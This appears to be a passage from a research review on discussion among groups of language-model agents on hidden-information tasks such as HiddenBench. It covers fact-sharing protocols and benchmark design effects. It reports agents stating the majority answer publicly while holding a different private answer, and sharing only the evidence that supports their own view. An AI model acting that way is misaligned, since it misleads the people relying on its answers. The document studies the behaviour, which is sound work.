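Across nine language models, the further the withholding rate was above this threshold, the less discussion generally helped. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on a third set of questions. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to always state the majority's answer, discussion lost nearly all its benefit. Forcing them never to do so helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models in that test already gave the same answers in public and in private.

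The name "withholding" can mislead, because the measure also counts honest changes of mind. If an agent reads a good argument for the majority's answer and accepts it, the formula counts the change as both withholding and internalization. The private answer also may not show what the model would otherwise have said, since it is a response to another prompt.

Groups gained less from discussion when their models reasoned before answering than when reasoning was switched off. Models that reasoned adopted the majority's answer privately more often, and they tended to share evidence for their own answer and leave out evidence against it. GPT-4o mini shared more of the facts its groups needed, but those groups were worse at using them.

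### Ways to get the facts into the discussion

Li and colleagues tested a simple protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't tell agents that their information differs.

| | Ordinary discussion | With the protocol |
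|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The protocol's gains would probably be smaller on the whole benchmark. The table covers only 18 of the 65 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on those 18 with ordinary discussion, but it scored 55.0% on all 65.

The protocol also suits hidden-profile tasks because the option that leads at first is always wrong, so asking for reasons against it pushes the group toward the correct one. On ordinary questions, where the first majority is often right, the same request could make agents abandon correct answers.

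*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much HiddenBench's design can affect results. The researchers gave a model notes from a HiddenBench discussion and asked it to decide. Qwen2.5-7B was right 91.3% of the time when it saw only the private facts and 5.6% when it saw only the shared facts. A rule that keeps the facts known to the fewest agents therefore looks excellent on this benchmark. The researchers then wrote 60 decision problems in which either the helpful or the misleading facts could be private. On these, Qwen was right 64.0% of the time with the rule and 64.5% with facts chosen at random.

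*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a more adaptive method. After each message, software asks every agent how likely it considers each option and estimates whether the message added new evidence. It then chooses whether to ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer or explain the disagreement, or to ask the agent that has spoken least for new facts. Removing the request for new facts reduced accuracy the most.

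With fixed rules for choosing these requests, average accuracy on HiddenBench across 12 models was 83%, compared with about 26% when agents simply took turns. For 11 of the models, at least one version of the method did as well as or better than agents that each had all the facts but could not discuss them. The methods probably did not face the same set of trials, which makes the comparison less reliable, because the published scores are fractions of 45 for the new method and of 195 for the other conditions. The software also simulates the possible requests before choosing one, which takes extra computation.

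Even when all the facts are available, a model may weigh them badly. In Imel and colleagues' decision problems, the notes labelled each fact with the names of the agents that held it, and the models gave extra weight to facts listed under several names. Those names were not independent confirmation, because the experimenters had given the same fact to several agents. When the shared facts were misleading and the helpful ones were private, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.
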